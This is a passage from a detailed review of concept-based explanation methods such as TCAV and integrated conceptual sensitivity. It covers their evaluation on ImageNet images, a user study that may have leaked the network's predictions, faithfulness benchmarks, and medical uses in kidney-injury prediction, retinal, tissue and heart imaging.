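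To remedy this, they added altered copies of the concept pictures, flipped or with changed contrast, brightness, hue and saturation. The copies raised the MCS for most layers, especially the deeper ones, under the concept-forgetting baseline, but helped only slightly under the black baseline. Regularising the classifier in various ways didn't help. TCAV didn't improve consistently with the extra copies, which fits Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that a count of signs can stay noisy even as the CAVs stabilise.

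### Zebras and basketball

The ImageNet examples have no known answers, so they can only illustrate the method. For 100 zebra pictures and the last layer of the EfficientNet-B3 network, TCAV and averaged ICS were both high for "zebra", "striped" and "horse". The methods differed on "zigzagged" and "dotted". TCAV gave these 0.0002 and 0.176, which would mean they count against "zebra", while their ICS scores overlapped with the null distribution from shuffled labels.

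Schrouff and colleagues then compared three zebra pictures taken at different distances. As the zebra filled more of the frame, the score for "striped" rose and the score for "horse" fell. One would hope for this result, but the team describes the pictures as cherry-picked.

The basketball example matters more because Kim and colleagues had found signs of racial bias in this class with TCAV. TCAV gave the ball, jersey, floor and hoop a score of 1 each, race 0.91 and gender 0.85. Averaged ICS ranked the ball first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey, and its scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from chance. A plausible reason for the ball's high score is that many of ImageNet's "basketball" pictures show only a ball.

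Schrouff and colleagues warn that the ICS result is "not a proof that this model is not biased". They tried a few pictures with strong minority attributes, which the network classified correctly, but a few hand-picked pictures are weak evidence. The race CAV was also the weakest of the set. Its classifier was right 75% of the time, compared with 94% for gender and about 99% for the game concepts, and a weak CAV would push ICS towards zero. The labels were also rough, since the researchers judged skin tone by appearance, and gender by appearance and by captions or web links.

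### The user study

Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict how an Inception model trained on ImageNet would classify images from the internet. Every participant saw the same 40 images, many of them deliberately chosen to be hard to classify, such as a cross between a donkey and a zebra. For each image, participants said whether they would label it "zebra" themselves and whether they expected "zebra" to be the model's top prediction.

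All participants received the list of 1,000 classes, sample training pictures, the network's overall accuracy, its 92% success rate on zebra pictures, and three sample predictions. One group of 27 received only this information. A second group of 28 also saw global ICS plots for six concepts: animal, striped, savannah, four-legged, horse shape, and colour. A third group of 23 saw the global plots plus the local ICS scores for each image.

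| | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Network agreed with most people | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| People disagreed about the label | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Network was wrong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between participants' guesses | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The last row is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Participants agreed about equally well in every group when they labeled the images themselves (0.57 to 0.63), so the local scores increased agreement about what the network would do, but not about what was in the picture.

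The rise to 0.82 amounts to about five more correct guesses out of 40 and was statistically significant. The gain on images the network got wrong was not significant, but with only 11 such images the study could easily have missed a real effect. Global explanations did not improve accuracy and may have slightly reduced it.

Schrouff and colleagues reply that the task was local by design and full of edge cases, so it may have been a poor test of global explanations. They add that some people in the third group combined both kinds of explanation, giving more weight to a positive local score for "animal" than to a negative one for "colour" because "animal" mattered more globally. This is plausible, but no group saw local scores alone, so we can't tell from the study whether the global plots helped.

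### Did the scores give away the answer?

Computing ICS for an image requires running the network on that image, so the third group's plots contained information about the output that participants had to guess.

Schrouff and colleagues mostly used a white image as the baseline for ImageNet. With that baseline, the credits for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the change in the zebra probability between the white image and the image being explained. If the network gives the image almost no chance of being a zebra, the change is small and the concept scores will usually all be near zero. If it gives a high probability, the change is large and "striped" or "animal" will probably get some of the credit. A participant could therefore answer "zebra" whenever the plots showed clear positive scores, without learning anything about how the network uses stripes.

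The instructions encouraged participants to infer the network's answer from the scores by telling them that positive scores mean a higher likelihood of "zebra" and negative scores a lower one. For the donkey-zebra cross, every score was zero and the network's answer was not "zebra". Some participants wondered whether they could trust zero scores as a sign of a negative prediction, so they had evidently noticed this possible shortcut.

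Schrouff and colleagues based the task on *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), which used a stricter protocol. Its participants first studied images with the network's answers and the explanations, then guessed the network's answers for new images without seeing explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues warned that if explanations stay visible during the test, one that leaks the prediction "would have a perfect score" without teaching anyone anything about the model. Under their protocol, heat maps from integrated gradients raised accuracy by about 15% on a task where the network relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. None of the six methods they tested helped on a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the network had misclassified.

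Researchers who study written explanations had already met this problem. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an extreme case, an explainer that produces a full stop for every positive example and a comma for every negative one. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase and colleagues (2020) proposed sorting explanations by whether they give away the output on their own, measuring the benefit within each group, and averaging the two results. They don't regard a leak as a fault in itself, since explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. It is hard to explain why a picture counts as a zebra without hinting that it does. Leaks become a problem when researchers treat a correct guess as proof of understanding.

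The ICS results look as if the scores partly leaked the network's answers. If the scores had revealed every answer and everyone had trusted them, accuracy would have been close to 1, even on the network's mistakes. But the gain was smallest where the network differed from human judgement, which is where better understanding should help most. Guessing that the network's answer would match the majority's would have been right for 19 of the 30 images with a clear human label, or 63%. A useful control would have been a group that saw the local plots without the concept names, since this would have removed the explanation but kept the leak.

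Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* how much a missing control can matter when language models replace human participants. They re-examined *ConSim* (2025), a test in which a language model reads concept explanations of a text classifier and predicts the classifier's outputs. The test replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 0" to stop the language model from classifying the texts itself. They added a dummy method whose only concept for each class was the class's real name. The dummy beat every genuine concept method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in any anonymised test and over-sampling the classifier's errors.

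A study with less room for leakage gave a less encouraging result. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to identify which attributes of synthetic images a network relied on, and checked their answers against the truth. People who compared images and the network's predictions did better than people who received concept-based explanations. The explanations weren't ICS scores, so the result doesn't refute the zebra study, but the experiment measures more directly whether people understand the model.

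### Faithfulness benchmarks from 2026

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model does, whether or not it helps anyone. Three works from 2026 test the faithfulness of other concept methods. None of them covers ICS, but they expose gaps in the evidence for it.

MCS measures only whether a score separates a needed concept from an irrelevant one, not whether it ranks two relevant concepts correctly, so the claim that the ball matters more than the hoop remains untested. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, built a benchmark that does test such rankings, for text classifiers. They specified how concepts such as age or work experience influence one another and had a language model write texts accordingly. They then changed one concept and regenerated the text to find that concept's true effect on the classifier's output, much as Goyal and colleagues did with the colour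 of the bars.

The best local method ordered pairs of concept changes correctly 74% of the time. It found a similar text that has the changed concept and compared the outputs. One global method combined TCAV with Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among contributors. Toker and colleagues list its top three concepts for two cases, and in each case only one of them belonged to the true top three.

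In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja tested whether one can recover a network's output from an explanation of it. For each class, they multiplied each concept's presence by its stated importance and added up the results. They then compared the probabilities this gave with the network's own, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Of seven methods that find their own concepts, the best had an error of 0.195 and the worst 0.932. One method matched the network's top class 99.7% of the time but still had an error of 0.384, because the rest of its probabilities were wrong.

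ICS scores would probably do badly on this test, since overlapping concepts count twice and the user's list may leave out something important. Judging the method on this would be somewhat unfair, because it was never presented as a complete account. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to deleting concepts is more damaging. Setting a concept to a fixed value may remove too little of it or disturb other concepts, and it can produce activations that no real image would, where the network's behaviour is unpredictable. The same objection applies to the concept-forgetting baseline, which produced the highest BAM scores.

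A strength of the ICS tests on ImageNet is their use of null distributions, which guard against mistaking an arbitrary direction for a meaningful one. This risk also arises in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which route a trained network's predictions through a list of concept scores. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models performed about as well with random directions as with a similar number of trained concepts, so good predictions don't show that the concepts mean what their labels suggest.

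## Health records and medical images

Schrouff and colleagues use a patient's diagnosis to motivate ICS, but they did not test it on any patients, and their user study had no clinical task. Their medical evidence consists of citations to three works that predate ICS, on health records, heart scans and breast tissue, which they list as successful uses of TCAV in healthcare.

### Predicting kidney injury

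In a companion study, *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) adapted TCAV to data that unfold over time. Six of the ten authors also wrote the ICS paper. Kim was not an author of the study, though the team thanked her for discussions. They posted it as a preprint in 2020 and published it in 2021.

Stripes are either in a photograph or not, but an infection develops over hours and shows up in many measurements at once. Mincu and colleagues therefore defined a concept as a window of time in a patient's record, with a start and an end, and compared it with windows from control patients. They tried three ways of building the CAV:

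- from the activations at the end of the window only
- from the activations at every time step in the window
- from the difference between the activations at the end and at the start

They also separated two questions. One is whether the concept is present in a patient at a given time, which they measured by checking whether the activations have recently moved in the direction of the CAV:

$$\mathrm{tCA}_C(t)=\frac{a_t-a_{t-dt}}{\|a_t-a_{t-dt}\|}\cdot v_C$$

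Here $a_t$ is the vector of activations at time $t$, and $dt$ is a fixed lag, which was 24 hours for the patient data. The score runs from −1 to 1. Because it compares two moments, it responds to the onset of a condition but gives little information about one that has been stable for days. To test whether the concept also influences the prediction, they computed conceptual sensitivity (CS) at every time step.

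Schrouff, Kim and colleagues first checked both scores on 10,000 artificial time series, each with ten features. Two concepts each added a wave to five features and switched on one of two labels. The presence score was negative before a concept appeared and turned sharply positive when it did. CS stayed close to zero for the concept unrelated to the label.

The patient data covered 47,296 adults and came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified intensive-care records. Each record became a series of one-hour steps with 70,770 possible features, most of them empty at any given hour. The model was a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in order and retains information from earlier ones. It predicted acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. This is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors grade from stage 1 to stage 3. The AUROC was 0.798, meaning the model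 assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen hour before an injury than to a randomly chosen other hour about 80% of the time.

#### Kidney injury as a concept

The first concept was kidney injury itself, a deliberately circular choice that served as a sanity check. The concept patients had normal kidney function at first and later developed stage 2 injury, while the controls had no injury. The team matched the groups on factors including age, sex, length of stay and deaths in hospital, so that the CAV wouldn't reflect differences in those factors instead.

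CAVs built from the end point looked best at first, with 81% to 91% accuracy depending on the layer. But when the team applied them to every hour of new patients' records, they detected the concept in only about 30% of the concept group's hours, compared with about 40% for the difference method. Some of the missed hours may have been correctly classified, because the test labelled every hour of those admissions as positive, including hours when the kidneys were still healthy. CAVs built from all of the last 24 hours generalised best, so the team used them from then on. CS was positive throughout, as expected for a concept that is nearly the same as the label. In one patient, the presence score began to climb about 48 hours before the stage 2 injury.

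#### Drugs as concepts

Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as naproxen, are a known risk to the kidneys. To build this concept, the team compared patients who received an NSAID and then had a kidney injury with patients who had a kidney injury without receiving an NSAID. Since both groups had a kidney injury, the CAV should represent whatever was different about the NSAID cases. The records did not establish that the drug caused the injury, so the CAV doesn't show that either.

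The results were weaker here. Accuracy on held-out samples fell from 80% in the first layer to 60% in the third, and on new patients it was roughly 55% to 65%. The presence score rose slightly before the injury, but it was about as high in control patients close to their own injury. The influence measured by CS was small. Mincu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model makes little use of the drug's effects or the CAV represents them badly.

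The team used antibiotics as a proxy for bacterial infection, and so for sepsis, another risk factor. The CAVs for antibiotics were 61% to 65% accurate, and CS indicated that the concept influenced the predictions. In one patient, the presence score rose shortly before the kidney injury rather than when the antibiotics were given. The team took this as a sign that the CAV doesn't simply detect a drug order. That may be right, but a CAV that partly captured the approaching injury would behave the same way.

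#### The failed sex concept

An earlier kidney model with the same architecture, trained on other data, had performed worse for women, so the team tested whether their model encoded sex, which was not among its inputs. They trained classifiers to distinguish women from men among patients who developed an injury, using data from the last 12 hours, the last 24 hours or the whole stay up to the injury. The classifiers' average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing.

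The test can't establish that the model ignores sex. Mincu and colleagues point out that the patients may have been too varied, or the windows may have missed the hours in which the sexes differ. A CAV also comes from a linear classifier, which can miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. The model performed about equally well for women and men (AUROC 0.86 and 0.84), but this doesn't show that it ignores sex either, because a model can use sex and still be equally accurate for both.

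#### From sensitivity to integrated gradients

Mincu and colleagues also encountered gradient saturation, because they computed CS on the predicted probability. They suggested that the scores might therefore suit alerts, where a doctor wants an explanation at the moment the risk crosses a threshold.

They also proposed integrated gradients as future work, to account for changes over time and allow local explanations. ICS would in effect combine their two scores, since it depends on both movement along the CAV and sensitivity to it. If the baseline were the same patient's activations from 24 hours earlier, ICS would estimate how much a concept contributed to the change in risk since then. The later paper used integrated gradients only for images, so this remains a suggestion.

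ICS would not address the study's other limitations. A clinician assessed the concepts and results, but nobody tested whether the explanations help doctors choose a treatment. The team also warns of confirmation bias, because a user can keep adjusting how the CAV is built until the expected concept appears.

### Retinas, tumours and hearts

Medical images had been a test case for concept vectors from the start. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The scale runs from 0 (no disease) to 4, and doctors look for different signs at each level. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that is typical of level 2. The network often mistook level 1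 for level 2, and its sensitivity to these aneurysms is a plausible cause. The one doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1, but the team did not retrain the network to test whether that would help.

Many medical signs come in degrees, so they are awkward to treat as yes-or-no concepts. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) replaced the concept classifier with a linear regression that finds the direction in which a measurement, such as the size of cell nuclei, increases. They applied it to a network that detects tumours in lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients. They also objected, three years before the ICS paper did, that TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities. Their alternative score divides the mean sensitivity by its standard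 deviation and multiplies the result by how well the regression fits. This reduced the score of a badly encoded concept to almost zero, but it doesn't measure the size of an influence, because the ratio would stay the same if every sensitivity were a hundred times smaller.

The heart study shows more clearly that a count of signs leaves out the size of the sensitivities. In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect coronary artery disease in heart scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of the 10,816 people, 778 had the disease. The concepts were standard measurements of heart function. They built a CAV for each concept from a separate group of 5,000 people without the disease, using the 1,000 with the highest values and the 1,000 with the lowest. They reported both the share of test cases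 with positive sensitivity and the mean sensitivity.

| Concept | Share positive | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low peak ejection rate | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% | 0.016 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate | 58.2% | 0.005 |

The concepts rank in the same order in both columns, but the top concept's share is less than twice the bottom concept's, while its mean sensitivity is about thirty times as large. The table includes no null distribution, so it is hard to tell whether the bottom rows differ from chance.

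For local explanations, Clough and colleagues used their network's decoder, a component that ordinary classifiers lack, to turn internal activations back into images of the heart. They could add or subtract the CAV for "low peak ejection rate" for one patient and watch the heart contract less or more strongly. This partly answers the worry that moving along a CAV may correspond to no real image. However, the decoder worked well only on outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle, and its images were too blurred to be useful on the raw scans.

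### Concept explanations in 2025 and 2026

One search each of arXiv and PubMed found no clinical study that applies ICS, though such a brief search could have missed one. The most similar work is probably *A Cognitive Explainer for Fetal ultrasound images classifier Based on Medical Concepts* (2022), which applies integrated gradients to a network whose inputs are medical concepts. Because each concept is an input feature, the method needs no CAV.

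Researchers actively use other concept methods, but these are still a minority approach. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies and noted that medical imaging relies mostly on local explanations added after training. In pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists TCAV among several concept-based methods. It notes that someone has to label examples of necrosis or dividing cells, but that pathologists can then check the explanations directly.

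Other work also pairs local and global explanations, without using ICS. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) describes a model that gives each tissue slide a list of concept contributions, then averages the lists over all tumour slides and over all normal slides. Averaged ICS moves from local to global explanations in the same way, but this model is designed to produce the contributions itself.

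Much recent work tries to avoid labelling by hand. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images and text together, mainly on judging whether a skin lesion was malignant. They used a separate model that matches images with text to score each picture against some 20,000 words. They then turned each word into a CAV by regression and averaged the sensitivities, keeping their magnitudes.

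For one model, the concepts "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin) raised the predicted chance of malignancy. The pictures that best matched these concepts instead showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. The scores also suggested that adding example cases to the prompt removed the model's reliance on ink for lighter skin but not for darker skin. Janizek and colleagues tested this by drawing coloured dots on generated pictures of skin, and the predictions changed as expected. Because they changed the images directly, this is much stronger evidence than a concept score alone. Anyone who had trusted the automatic label "purpura" would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

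Like TCAV and ICS, the method requires a model's gradients, so the team could not apply it to commercial models available only through an interface. They used small open models and public datasets.

In *MEDCONCEPT*, Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find concepts in a model of abdominal CT scans and matched each one to a medical term. A language model then checked the terms against the patient's radiology report. The report supported about a third of the 25 strongest concepts in a typical scan in one dataset, and fewer than a tenth in the other. Reports often leave out normal findings, so an unsupported concept isn't necessarily wrong. But even a supported concept shows only that the finding is present in the patient, not that it influenced the model, so Mincu and colleagues had good reason to score presence and influence separately. Haque and colleagues leave validation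 by clinicians to future work.

There is little evidence on how concept explanations affect clinicians. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compares integrated gradients, counterfactuals (which show how a case would have to differ to change the prediction) and simple rules, but not concept explanations. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, studied sonographers who estimated the age of a fetus using a model whose explanations compared each case with typical examples. Explanations that didn't match how the sonographers made their own decisions could lower both their trust and their performance. Concept explanations might do better because clinicians can choose the concepts, but a network may still weigh those concepts in ways that no clinician would.
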